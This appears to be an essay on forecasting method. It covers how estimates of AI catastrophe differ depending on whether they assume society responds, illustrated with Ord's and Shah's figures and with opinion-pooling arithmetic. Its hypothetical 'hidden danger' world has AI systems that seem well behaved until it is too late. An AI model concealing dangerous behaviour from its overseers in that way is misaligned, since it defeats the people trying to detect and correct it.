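# Combining estimates of AI catastrophe that assume different responses from society

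## What an estimate of AI catastrophe assumes about society's response

For some years, people who study or build artificial intelligence have given catastrophe estimates, which are stated probabilities that AI will cause a defined catastrophe by a stated date. Estimates for the most extreme catastrophes are informally called "P(doom)". Published figures run from below 1% to above 95%. Much of that spread reflects real disagreement about the technology, but some may come from different assumptions about how society will respond. Two experts with the same beliefs about AI can report different numbers if one assumes that safety work and policy stay as they are and the other allows for what governments, laboratories and researchers will probably do once the danger becomes hard to miss.

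### Ord's two numbers

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or through an unrecoverable collapse or dystopia. The estimate covers all causes, including asteroids, engineered pandemics and AI. Ord lowered his figures because he expects people to notice the growing risks and make substantial efforts against them.

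Ord compares this to Russian roulette. Humanity is heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, but he thinks it will remove one before the trigger is pulled, and with real effort it might remove the other too. Two bullets in six chambers make a 1 in 3 risk. Ord gave that figure himself in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, when Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) asked how seriously people should take the 1 in 6. He said 1 in 3 was his best guess for a century in which humanity carries on "mostly ignoring these risks". He also wondered whether it should be the headline figure, since determined action could remove roughly that much risk.

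Ord says in the book that he printed the lower number because an estimate based on business as usual would mislead, by overstating the chance that the catastrophe actually happens. In the interview he added that such an estimate is also harder to interpret. A probability is normally a best guess that something will occur, but if the guess is conditional on "certain trends" holding, someone has to say which trends, and whether they hold at their present level or keep to their present course. Koehler suggested that business as usual meant roughly continuing today's efforts, as opposed to doing nothing. Ord agreed, but added that the phrase is quite hard to define. Her reading is still ambiguous, because if funding for safety research has been doubling every few years, "as usual" could mean today's budget or continued doubling, which would produce very different levels of funding over a century.

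The response-inclusive number has an awkwardness of its own, which Ord conceded: it depends partly on whether readers take the author's advice.

Other people can also easily leave out the assumption when they repeat the figure. The podcast's introduction to the same episode gives a 1 in 6 chance of humanity "being extinguished this century", which omits the response and changes existential catastrophe to extinction. The opening sentence of the review of *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years, also without mentioning the response.

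Ord's two estimates, 1 in 3 under business as usual and 1 in 6 with the expected response, both concern total risk. For unaligned AI alone he gives 1 in 10, and he gave no business-as-usual counterpart when he explained that figure to Wiblin and colleagues. Doubling it to 1 in 5 would assume that the response works equally well against every danger. If the separate risks simply add up and the response makes none of them worse, Ord's totals are compatible with a business-as-usual figure for AI anywhere from 10% (the response does nothing about AI) to about 27% (the response reduces only the risk from AI). His explanation does include a 20%, but that is the chance that humanity loses control of its future once it has created something more intelligent than itself, with society's response still included. He multiplies it by a 50% chance that humanity creates such a system this century to get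 the 1 in 10.

### Whether the response will come

Ord halved the risk because he expected people to respond to it. For AI and engineered pandemics, the two largest risks on his list, he expected signs "impossible to ignore" as the technologies matured, along with near misses that would alert people to the danger. He also thought the arguments themselves could persuade a wide public.

Four years later, Ord reviewed the evidence in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024. Covid was the kind of warning shot he had in mind, yet he reported that spending on defenses against future pandemics had been disappointing in Britain and worse in the United States. He had written in the book that humanity would unite against a clear and present danger, but during Covid it united for only a few months before polarizing along the old lines. Governments had moved faster on AI than he might have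 feared, but so had the largest technology companies, which were now racing one another. He called the overall picture for AI mixed and said that none of his figures had changed much.

Ord still thinks that a visible threat could prompt a serious response. Speaking to Wiblin again on 2 July 2026, he argued that people who dismiss the prospect of an agreement between the United States and China assume that the dangers will stay as abstract as they are today, whereas gradual progress would make the threat visible to both governments. He may be right, but the pandemic is a nearer test of this idea, and that visible threat prompted less action than he expected. A reasonable person could put the chance of a serious response well above or well below Ord's estimate, and so reach a different forecast without disagreeing with him about AI.

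### The arithmetic

An adaptive response is action beyond present practice that society takes because the danger grows or becomes visible: research, regulation, pauses, defenses. A business-as-usual estimate, written b, is the probability of catastrophe if there is no such response. A response-inclusive estimate, written u, is the probability after allowing for whatever response the expert expects. It is a plain forecast. Two more quantities connect them. The response probability r is the chance that an adaptive response occurs, and a is the risk that remains if it does. Then

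u = r·a + (1 − r)·b

The overall risk is the risk if society responds, multiplied by the probability that it does, plus the risk if society doesn't respond, multiplied by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an expert thinks the risk is 30% if nothing changes and 10% if society responds, and that a response is 50% likely. Her forecast is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30%, which is 20%. If asked for "the risk from AI", she could truthfully answer 30%, assuming nothing changes, or 20%, accounting for the chance of a response.

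The response factor m is one person's response-inclusive estimate divided by the same person's business-as-usual estimate, m = u/b. Hers is two thirds. Dividing the formula through by b gives

m = 1 − r·(1 − a/b)

so the factor depends on how likely the response is and on what share of the risk it would remove. Nothing in the algebra keeps m below 1. In the 2026 conversation Ord granted that even a moratorium on superintelligence could backfire, for instance by leaving many developers crowded just under the permitted threshold, ready to race when it lifts. If a response made things worse, a would exceed b and the forecast would be higher than the business-as-usual figure.

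Ord's factor for total risk is one half, which fixes r and a only in combination. His numbers fit a response that is certain to occur and halves the risk, an even chance of a response that removes the risk altogether, or a 75% chance of one that removes two thirds of it. The factor does rule out any r below 50%, because even a perfect response could not halve the overall risk if it were less likely than that. Ord's own image has three outcomes: two bullets left, one, or none. Probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25% for these would also give an average risk of 1 in 6. With more than two outcomes, a becomes an average over all the responses that might occur, from weak to very effective.

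The formula is exact when a and b are the risks in the worlds where a response does and does not in fact occur. Someone who gives a business-as-usual estimate, however, usually holds society's effort fixed and asks how AI would then turn out. That estimate can differ from b because danger makes a response more likely. Suppose AI has an even chance of proving harmless. If it is dangerous, society has an 80% chance of responding, and the risk is 20% with a response and 60% without one. If it is harmless, society does not respond. With effort held fixed at no response, the risk is 30%. But the worlds in which no response occurs are mostly the harmless ones, and the risk among them is only 10%. The correct forecast is 14%. Using 30% for b, with the 40% overall chance of a response, gives 26%, nearly double. The formula is therefore safe to use with a business-as-usual estimate only when the chance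 of a response does not vary much with how dangerous AI turns out to be. The response factor avoids this problem because it uses only the expert's two answers (here 14% and 30%), not r or a.

What counts as "present practice" also changes over time. In a 2024 talk, Ord listed what governments had done about AI in the preceding sixteen months, which included American export controls on advanced chips, an executive order from President Biden, a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union at a British summit, and new AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain. An expert writing in 2020 would have counted all of this as adaptive response, but an expert who assumed business as usual in 2024 included it in the baseline. Two business-as-usual estimates from different years may therefore assume different responses from society.

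Estimates can also fall because of new evidence rather than society's response. Ord gives the example of climate change. Policy has reduced the risk by lowering emissions below the path they would otherwise have followed. Separately, scientists have narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which suggests that the worst outcomes were less likely all along. A response factor should include only the effect of the lower emissions.

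### Pooling, and the other things a number can hide

Pooling combines several people's probabilities into one, and there are three common methods. The mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of people, and a few very high answers can raise it a lot. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. The geometric mean of odds is found by converting each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 1 to 4, then multiplying the odds of all n people together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back into a probability. All three methods require that everyone answered the same question. If some people gave b and others gave u, the pooled figure will generally fall between the two, at a point that depends on who was in the group.

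The response is only one of several things that people leave unstated. Ord's 1 in 10 for AI illustrates most of the others:

- **The outcome.** Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI is an extinction risk. A future in which humans survive at the behest of AI would count for him as an existential catastrophe.
- **The cause.** *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a post by the forum writer MichaelA, lists five kinds of AI disaster, among them systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, and finds it unclear which of them Ord's "unaligned AI" includes.
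- **The date.** Ord's horizon is a century, and he dates a catastrophe to the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies.
- **The condition.** His figure is 10% outright and 20% if smarter-than-human AI arrives.

A well-written question can settle all four with a definition and a deadline, but these don't settle what an expert assumes about society's response. Two experts can agree to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100, given smarter-than-human AI, and still make different assumptions about whether anyone tries to stop it.

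Differences in what estimates assume about society's response matter when the estimates are combined, even though the numbers are rough. Ord's caption warns that each of his figures could easily be a factor of 3 too high or too low, and MichaelA thought even that was suspiciously precise. A factor of two for society's response fits within that margin. Ord said in the 2020 interview that someone who put the risk from AI at 2% would not need to act very differently from someone who put it at 10%, and that seems right for a single reader deciding whether to take the subject seriously. But when many people's estimates are combined, their individual misjudgments partly cancel, while a difference in what they were asked, or thought they were asked, does not. Also, a person who has no idea whether the business-as-usual risk is 10% or 50% may still be fairly confident that a serious response would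 halve it.

Omitting what an estimate assumes about society's response makes two errors easy. Someone compiling a survey or list may pool business-as-usual estimates with ones that include the response. The pooled figure then measures neither the risk if society carries on as it is nor the risk given how society is expected to respond. A modeler may also double count the response by taking an estimate that already includes it and applying a response discount, a further reduction for the action society can be expected to take. In Ord's terms, this is like taking one bullet out of the gun and then lowering the odds again because somebody is sure to take a bullet out.

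## What averaging does to estimates with different assumptions

### Ten experts who agree

Suppose ten experts hold the same beliefs about AI. Each puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if society makes no adaptive response and at 5% if it does, and each thinks a response is 60% likely. Each expert's overall forecast is therefore 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%. They then answer a survey question about "the probability of an AI catastrophe" that doesn't mention society's response. Five assume society makes no adaptive response and answer 30%, while the other five give their overall forecast of 15%.

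The mean of the ten answers is 22.5%. The geometric mean of odds is a little lower, about 21.6%, because it averages odds of 3 to 7 with odds of 3 to 17. Any of the ten experts would put the risk at 30% without a response, 5% with one and 15% overall, so neither average matches any expert's answer to any version of the question. The experts agree with each other, but the results seem to show two camps, one twice as worried as the other, and someone might mistakenly attribute the split to the experts' training or employers.

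Both pooling methods normally guarantee that this can't happen. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call the guarantee unanimity preservation: if everyone in a group holds the same opinions, those become the group's opinions. If all ten experts had answered the same question, either method would have returned exactly 30% or exactly 15%. The guarantee fails here because the ten numbers are not probabilities of the same event. (Dietrich and List do think a group should sometimes depart from a unanimous answer. If each member has separate private evidence for a high probability, the group should go higher still. But that is a reason to move away from a number everyone accepts, and here nobody accepts 22.5%.)

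It is possible to work out what someone would have to believe in order to forecast 22.5%. If a share s of the group reports b and the rest report u, the mean is

s·b + (1 − s)·u = b − (1 − s)·r·(b − a)

This average equals the forecast of someone who agrees with the experts about a and b but puts the chance of a response at (1 − s)·r instead of r. When half the group reports b, that chance is 30%, half of what all ten experts believe. It is half only because five of them happened to read the question as asking for b.

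A larger survey would not help, because if ten thousand experts were split evenly in the same way, the mean would still be 22.5%, with a much narrower margin of error.

The mean also depends on how many people report each figure. If two of the ten report b, it is 18%, and if eight do, it is 27%, even though their beliefs are the same. This makes comparisons between groups unreliable. Suppose one survey covers safety researchers and another covers economists, and both groups hold the beliefs above. If 80% of the safety researchers estimate the risk without a response and 80% of the economists give forecasts, the safety researchers' mean will be 50% higher. The same effect can hide a real difference. Suppose a second group believes the risk is 20% without a response and 10% overall, both a third lower than the first group's estimates. If 80% of the second group report the risk without a response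 and only 20% of the first group do, both means will be 18%.

Comparisons between years have the same problem, and events can change the split. Suppose the survey runs again after several governments have passed laws on AI. The news reminds the experts that society can respond, so the share reporting b falls from 80% to 20% and the mean drops from 27% to 18%. If the experts expected those laws all along, none of them thinks the risk has changed, even though the laws appear to have cut it by a third.

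The median does not solve the problem either. In a group of eleven with these beliefs, the median is 15% if five people report b and 30% if six do, so one person's reading of the question can double the result. The median changes more gradually when experts disagree about the risk itself. Suppose two experts hold each of five views, with business-as-usual risks of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and each thinks the expected response halves the risk. The median is 30% if all ten report b, 20% if one expert from each pair reports b and the other reports u, and 15% if all ten report u. People usually prefer the median because a few extreme answers can't move it far, but it can still move far when half the group answers a different question.

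Choosing between the mean and the geometric mean of odds makes little difference here, since they give 22.5% and 21.6%. The choice matters when answers are orders of magnitude apart. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one forecaster at 0.1% and another at 50%. The mean is about 25%, while the paper calculates about 3% using logarithmic pooling, of which the geometric mean of odds is the simplest case. The paper also cites evidence that logarithmic pooling performs very well on real data. That is a good reason to use it when people disagree about one event, but applying a formula to a list of numbers can't reveal which event each person meant.

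### Two experts and one condition

The obvious remedy is to ask everyone for an estimate under the same assumption, such as business as usual. Even then, there are two ways to average the answers, and they can give very different results.

Suppose two experts, Anna and Ben, both believe that a response from society would completely remove the risk of AI catastrophe. Anna thinks there is only a 10% chance that society won't respond, but that the risk would be 50% if it didn't. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance of no response and a 10% risk in that case. Both therefore forecast an overall risk of 5%, because 10% of 50% is the same as 50% of 10%.

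One way to combine the pair's estimates of the risk if society fails to respond is to average them, which gives 30%. Another is to average all their beliefs first and then calculate the conditional risk. Their average probability that society fails to respond is 30%, and their average probability that it fails to respond and a catastrophe follows is 5%. Dividing 5% by 30% gives 16.7%. Both calculations use the same beliefs and weight the two people equally, but the first result is nearly double the second.

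In statistical terms, linear pooling (taking the mean) does not commute with conditioning, so the order of the two steps affects the result. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) traces the problem to the fact that the average of several products is generally not the product of the averages. Each expert's 5% is the chance of no response multiplied by the risk given no response. Dividing the average of these products by the average chance of no response gives an average of the risks weighted by the probability each person gave to no response, rather than the simple average. Anna gave it 10% and Ben 50%, so Ben's risk estimate of 10% gets five times the weight of Anna's 50%.

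An example in Yang's *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) gives a reason to weight them that way. One expert on a disease thinks there is a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. Both then learn that there is an outbreak, so the first becomes certain that it is mild and the second remains certain that it is severe. Someone who hears only these final opinions has no reason to prefer either, but someone who also heard the earlier ones has reason to trust the first expert less, because that expert thought an outbreak unlikely. Yang concludes that the two orders of averaging ought to give different answers, because the earlier opinions are evidence of who predicts well. The orders should agree when the experts gave the condition the same probability, since learning that it holds then gives no reason to trust one more than the other.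 If Anna and Ben had both put the chance of no response at 30%, the answer would be 30% in either order.

Other writers have treated the mismatch as a defect. In 1964 Madansky proposed that a group should be "externally Bayesian". According to RAND's summary of *Externally Bayesian Groups*, this means that the group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability. Dietrich and List say that when a group receives information, it should not matter whether the members update before or after their opinions are combined. They warn that otherwise someone could manipulate the group's opinion by choosing when to release information.

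Russell and colleagues show that a group can also lose money by averaging its members' probabilities. In their example, a company owns an anvil factory and a balloon factory. Half the board gives the anvil factory a 2/3 chance of success and the balloon factory 1/3, and the other half believes the reverse. Everyone agrees that the two outcomes are independent. A broker offers a bet that costs $20,000 and pays $37,000 if exactly one factory succeeds. Every member puts the chance of that at 5/9, so the board accepts. The anvil factory then fails, so the bet will pay only if the balloon factory succeeds. The members' average probability for that is 1/2, so the board also pays $18,000 for a bet that returns $37,000 if the balloon factory fails. Exactly one of the two bets will pay, so the company has spent $38,000 to get back $37,000. If the anvil factory had succeeded, the broker would have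 offered a bet on the balloon factory succeeding and made the same profit.

Logarithmic pooling avoids this, and Genest's *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* proves that under certain regularity conditions it is the only method that does. For Anna and Ben it gives 25% in either order. Without a response, Anna's odds of catastrophe are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, and the geometric mean of those odds is 1 to 3, or 25%. Pooling all their beliefs first gives the same odds. Anna and Ben both assign 5% to "no response, catastrophe", so the geometric mean is 5%. Anna assigns 5% to "no response, no catastrophe" and Ben assigns 45%, so the geometric mean is 15%, three times as large. The order makes no difference because ruling out some possibilities leaves the ratios between the pooled probabilities of the others unchanged, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) explains.

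But the method raises the pair's overall forecast of catastrophe above the 5% that Anna and Ben both give. The remaining possibility is that society responds and all is well, to which Anna gives 90% and Ben 50%. The geometric mean is about 67%. The three numbers 5, 15 and 67 add up to 87, so one has to scale them up to make 100%, and the chance of catastrophe becomes 5.7%. Pooling their two overall forecasts of catastrophe directly would have given 5%.

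*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes this as a failure of coherent marginalization, meaning that pooling the probability of a compound event gives a different result from pooling the probabilities of its parts and adding them up. Linear pooling avoids this problem, but its result depends on whether the estimates are conditioned before or after pooling. The paper cites work by O'Hagan and colleagues showing that no formula avoids both problems. Russell and colleagues also prove that no method can commute with conditioning while treating all people alike, treating all possibilities alike and respecting every probability on which the members agree. Using different conditions, Yang finds that the only methods that always commute with conditioning adopt one expert's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

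One reply is that a pooled distribution isn't any single person's belief, so it needn't behave like one. The 2022 paper attributes this reply to Lindley and to Genest and Zidek, who wrote *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986). The reply seems right for a survey, which summarizes opinions and doesn't act on them. It is less reassuring for a foundation or government office that allocates money according to pooled estimates, because such a body acts as a single decision-maker and can contradict itself much as the board did.

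Which figure to use for Anna and Ben depends on the purpose. If society has not responded by 2040, Ben will be less surprised than Anna, so Yang's reasoning would give Ben's view of the danger more weight. But Ben's better prediction was about politics. If Anna builds AI systems and Ben studies governments, her misjudgment of governments is little evidence of whether she is right about the systems. Linear pooling can't allow for this because it gives each person a single weight for all subjects. Dietrich and List consider giving people more weight in their own field and find that the resulting numbers can break the rules of probability.

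For someone asking today how dangerous AI would be without a response, the plain average of 30% seems more defensible than 16.7%, because nothing has happened yet to discredit either expert. It would still be better to publish each expert's chance of a response beside their business-as-usual estimate, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice of average. Another option is to use imprecise probabilities instead of a single number, a method that Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) include in their survey, *Opinion Pooling*. The pair's answer could then be the whole range from 10% to 50%.

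### Seeing no response, and imagining one prevented

So far in the example, "without a response" has meant that the experts learn there is no response. It can also mean that they imagine preventing one, which can lead to a different probability of catastrophe.

Philosophers illustrate the difference with a pair of sentences from Adams, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces: "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have." Judging the first sentence means keeping everything known about the actual world and adding a fact to it, so anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept it. The second is about what would have followed if a single event had been different, and it is true only if another assassin was ready to act.

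"Assume business as usual" can be read conditionally or causally. On the conditional reading, forecasters estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if they learned that society never responded. On the causal reading, they estimate how likely it would be if something prevented society from responding. As in the earlier example of harmless AI, a failure to respond is evidence about how dangerous AI is, whereas preventing a response would not change the danger AI itself poses.

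Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the danger is visible because AI systems misbehave openly long before they can do catastrophic harm. The risk without a response from society is 20%, and society has a 90% chance of responding. In the second, the danger is hidden because the systems seem well behaved until it is too late. The risk without a response is 60%, and society has a 10% chance of responding.

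On the causal reading, the business-as-usual risk is 40%, the average of 20% and 60%, because preventing a response doesn't affect whether the danger is visible or hidden. On the conditional reading, the risk is 56% (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60%). Society fails to respond in 10% of the visible cases and 90% of the hidden ones, so someone who learns that no response occurred should think it 90% likely that the danger was hidden.

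If visible danger carried a 60% risk and hidden danger a 20% risk, the causal answer would still be 40%, but the conditional answer would fall to 24%. The worst dangers would usually have provoked a response, so the lack of one would suggest a lower risk. The conditional reading can therefore give a higher or a lower number than the causal one, and a modeler can't correct for the difference without knowing how each expert thinks danger and response are related.

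The problem of the ten experts can also arise less obviously. If a survey tells everyone to assume business as usual, two people with identical beliefs might answer 40% and 56% because one reads the instruction causally and the other conditionally. The average, 48%, fits neither reading. Small changes in wording may affect which reading people choose. "If governments were unable to act" suggests the causal reading, and "given that no major AI law has passed by 2040" suggests the conditional one. "If policy stays as it is" could easily be read either way.

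Prediction markets have the same problem, because a conditional bet is tied to what actually happens. Dynomight explains in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the buyer of such a bet gets the money back if the condition fails, and that otherwise the contract pays out according to the result. A contract on catastrophe that applied only if no response occurred would therefore track the 56%. Dynomight objects that this is the wrong number for choosing what to do, since the chance of A when one observes B may differ from the chance of A when one does B. The objection is aimed at futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to choose policies using such markets. Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the problem disappears if the market is conditional on decisions made at random. In the example, if a coin toss settled whether society responded, a failure to respond would reveal nothing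 about the danger, and both readings would give 40%. That may work for small decisions, but no government will decide at random whether to regulate AI. The person writing the question therefore has to say which reading is meant.

The causal reading can also remove the conflict between the two orders of averaging. Leitgeb's *Imaging all the People* demonstrates this with an example in which two people know that a basket holds either an apple and a banana, just a pear, or just an apple. The first person gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the second gives each 1/3. They then hear that there is no banana in the basket.

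If the banana was never there, they should rule out the possibility that included it and rescale the others. The probability of an apple becomes 1/5 for the first person and 1/2 for the second, which averages to 35%. Averaging their beliefs before ruling anything out gives 33%. But suppose that the speaker loves bananas and would have taken one if it had been there. Then a basket that held an apple and a banana now holds just an apple, so all the probability of the first possibility moves to the third. The probability of an apple stays at 1/3 for the first person and 2/3 for the second, and the average is 50% whether we average their beliefs before or after moving the probability.

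Philosophers call this way of moving probability "imaging". Leitgeb uses a theorem Gärdenfors published in 1982, which shows that imaging is the only kind of update that gives the same result before or after linear pooling, whatever weights the people have. The order doesn't matter because the rule for moving probability doesn't depend on how likely anyone thought the condition was. Someone imagining a response prevented moves the probability of each world with a response to the same world without one. An expert who thought the response nearly certain keeps full weight, and Anna and Ben's average stays at 30%.

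The result holds only if everyone agrees about what taking away the response would change. It holds for two experts who disagree only about how dangerous AI is. It may fail if one thinks companies would slow down voluntarily without regulation and the other thinks they would speed up, because they would be imagining different consequences of the same change. Question writers can reduce this problem by specifying what stays fixed, for instance that governments pass no new laws but companies remain free to act.

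In Ord's image of Russian roulette, the gun has two bullets in it unless somebody takes one out. This fits the causal reading, because the fact that nobody has taken one out is not evidence of how many there were.

### When danger and response go together

Estimating the danger and the response separately and then multiplying can also give the wrong answer in these two worlds. Suppose a response removes 80% of the risk in either world. Where the danger is visible, a 90% chance of a response cuts the 20% risk by 72%, to 5.6%. Where it is hidden, a 10% chance of a response cuts the 60% risk by only 8%, to 55.2%. The worlds are equally likely, so the true overall risk is 30.4%. Using the average risk of 40% and the average chance of a response of 50% would instead give 24%.

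A modeler who has only the averages would start with a 40% risk without a response. The average chance of a response is 50%, and a response removes 80% of the risk, so the modeler would reduce the 40% by two fifths and get 24%. Every input is correct, but the answer is too low by more than a fifth because the response mostly happens in the world where the risk is lower to begin with.

If visible danger is the worse kind, the modeler overestimates the risk instead of underestimating it. The visible risk falls from 60% to 16.8% and the hidden risk from 20% to 18.4%, so the true figure is 17.6%. The modeler's averages haven't changed, so they still give 24%.

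| Risk without a response | Response prevented | No response observed | True forecast | Averages multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% if visible, 60% if hidden | 40% | 56% | 30.4% | 24% |
| 60% if visible, 20% if hidden | 40% | 24% | 17.6% | 24% |

(The two 24s in the second row agree only by chance.)

The size of the error has a formula. Write e for the share of the risk that a response removes, and assume that it is the same in every world. Then

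u = (average b) × (1 − e × average r) − e × Cov(b, r)

where b and r are the risk without a response and the chance of a response in each world. The last term contains their covariance, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. To calculate it, one takes each world's distance from the average risk, multiplies it by the same world's distance from the average chance of a response, and averages the products. In the first row of the table, the visible world is 20 points below average on risk and 40 points above average on response, and the hidden world is the reverse, so the covariance is −0.08. Multiplying by 0.8 gives −0.064, and subtracting a negative number adds 6.4 points to the forecast. In the second row the covariance is positive and the same 6.4 points come off. The modeler's method is right only when the covariance is zero.

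This is also why using a causal estimate in the earlier formula, u = r·a + (1 − r)·b, is unsafe. In the first row, the formula gives the correct 30.4% with the conditional figures (56% where no response occurs and 4.8% where one does), but 24% with the causal figures (40% and 8%).

The response factor also depends on whether the business-as-usual estimate is causal or conditional. Dividing the forecast by the causal estimate gives 0.76 in the first row and 0.44 in the second, which correctly indicates that the response does more good when it comes where the danger is greatest. Dividing by the conditional estimate gives 0.54 and 0.73, which reverses the order. The factor can still convert one of an expert's answers into the other, but only if the business-as-usual estimate is interpreted the same way as when the factor was calculated.

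It isn't clear which row better describes AI. Ord expects near misses and signs that nobody could ignore, which suggests the second row, where society responds more strongly to greater dangers. The first row may be closer because a system capable enough to be very dangerous might also be able to hide the danger, and a danger that arrives suddenly leaves little time to react. Each row could also be right about different kinds of catastrophe, and then a single discount on the total risk would be too large for some kinds and too small for others.

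The same error can arise when averaging across people as well as across possible worlds. Suppose Anna thinks AI would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe without a response, but puts the chance of no response at only 10%, perhaps because she expects others to see the danger as clearly as she does. Ben is less worried about AI and less hopeful about governments, so his numbers are 10% and 50%. Each of them would multiply their own two numbers and forecast a 5% risk, so averaging their forecasts gives 5%. A modeler who instead averages the business-as-usual risks from one survey and the chances of no response from another gets 30% for both, and multiplying these gives 9%.

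## Individual estimates and the lists that combine them

Real experts seldom set out their assumptions as clearly as Anna and Ben. Most give a single number in an interview or a post, and the people who repeat it shorten the sentence it came in. Rohin Shah's 2019 estimate is a well-documented example, because readers questioned the number in public and he answered them.

### Rohin Shah's 90%

Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. That August, Asya Bergal and two other researchers interviewed him for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the transcript, *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Bergal asked how likely it is that "by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". Shah answered 80 to 90%. He worried that 90% was far too confident about something nobody can predict, but said that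 figure still felt closest.

Shah later described the world he had in mind as one where the AI safety field has vanished but its past work remains. That world still has conscientious AI researchers who were not influenced by effective altruism or the rationalist community, the two movements behind much of the field. Shah thought humanity would still be fine because those researchers would notice failures and correct them. His condition removes only the safety field's future work, so his 90% still includes much of society's response.

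Other versions of the claim soon appeared. Bergal's post announcing the interview gave a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention", but didn't say whose intervention. In the narrower summary above the transcript, the 90% is the chance that AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans" (pursuing a goal that brings it into conflict with them), even if current longtermists do nothing more. Longtermists are people who give great weight to humanity's long-run future, and many of them work on AI safety. Someone who saw only Bergal's sentence could take the remaining 10% as the risk if nobody makes any further effort, which is close to a business-as-usual estimate, whereas the summary's wording leaves room for companies, governments and most AI researchers to act.

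In a comment on Bergal's post, Wei Dai complained that the versions described different risks. If the 90% applied to all of them, Shah would have to think that AI had almost no chance of causing a disaster short of extinction, which Dai considered much too strong a claim. Shah replied that the summary's wording was the best of those Dai had listed. He pointed to a note, added to the transcript at his request, that limits his answers to AI systems that pursue goals other than ours. He also said that at another time of day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

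Dai's complaint was about the outcome. Shah addressed whose effort was missing in a separate exchange, where he compared his estimate with Ord's. He wrote that his own 1 in 10 assumed no action from longtermists, while Ord's 1 in 5 assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI of human ability) arrives this century. To compare the two, Shah supposed that longtermists could halve the risk, which made his unconditional estimate 1 in 20 and the difference from Ord fourfold. Without that adjustment, the difference looks twofold. A list that shows Ord's unconditional estimate of 10% beside Shah's 10% makes the two seem to agree, although Shah's unconditional estimate is 5%, half of Ord's.

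Shah called the 1 in 20 "very made up", even more so than the 1 in 10. Later in the thread he revised both after thinking about a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it. He was pessimistic about such scenarios and said they should perhaps add 5 percentage points to his estimate without longtermists and 4 to his unconditional one, which would make them about 15% and 9%.

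Shah's revision raises his estimate of the risk and lowers the share of it that he expects the response to remove. He expects longtermists' work to remove half of the original 10% but only a fifth of the 5 points he added, so his response factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Someone who heard only about the 15% and halved it as before would get 7.5% instead of 9%. As in the example of hidden danger, Shah expects the response to help least where the danger arrives most suddenly.

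Shah described a third baseline in the Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*. He again gave a 5% chance of extinction with everyone's efforts included and 10% if longtermists do nothing, calling these his cached answers and leaving out the extra points. He stressed that the 10% still includes everyone else's efforts, since he expects other people to act. He said the chance might be 33%, 50% or 70% if literally no one tries to prevent extinction. In that scenario, developers train a language model on human feedback in the most obvious way and deploy it even when it is plainly causing harm during training.

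One person's estimate of the risk therefore runs from 5% to 70%, depending on who he assumes will respond. The 10% estimate assumes that most of society does more than it does now, and the 33–70% estimate assumes that people do less. Neither is strictly a business-as-usual estimate, which would presumably lie between them. A response factor calculated from his estimates depends heavily on which of these you divide by. Dividing 5% by 10% gives 0.5, but dividing it by 33–70% gives between 0.07 and 0.15.

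Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In June 2026 Wiblin introduced him as disagreeing with most safety researchers, who expect AI to acquire disastrously wrong goals unless people make "a massive effort" to prevent it. Shah said there was no particularly compelling argument that this happens by default. "By default" has yet another meaning here, since people could still make a good deal of effort without making a massive one.

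### Aird's database

In 2020 Michael Aird, the "MichaelA" who commented on Ord's figures, published a *Database of existential risk estimates*. He had noticed that people kept citing one informal 2008 survey of researchers, which by a later account had only 13 participants. He expected people to repeat Ord's numbers in the same way for years, and hoped that collecting every estimate he could find would make readers rely less on any one source.

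The database's main sheet holds unconditional estimates, which Aird described as people's probabilities that things will actually occur, and a separate sheet holds conditional estimates. By that rule, Ord's 1 in 6 belongs on the main sheet and his 1 in 3 on the other. If every entry is on the right sheet, a user can average a column of the main sheet without mixing forecasts with business-as-usual estimates.

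Aird said the estimates in the spreadsheet's main sheet were all unconditional "unless I made mistakes". He warns in the notes that it is often hard to know what conditions an estimator assumed, and asks readers to tell him where he has misread someone. The entries in each category also cover different periods, and some concern extinction while others concern existential catastrophe more broadly. Many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers.

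The entries depended heavily on how Aird read the sources. For example, a reader sent in a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, quoted in William Poundstone's book *The Doomsday Calculation*. Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank. He explained that people who say something will happen may mean that it is more likely than not, or only that others should pay it more attention. He was also unsure whether Tipler meant extinction or just the end of civilization as we know it. A blank would be equally appropriate when nobody knows what response from society an estimate assumes, but a percentage on its own looks complete, and putting it on the main sheet treats it as a forecast.

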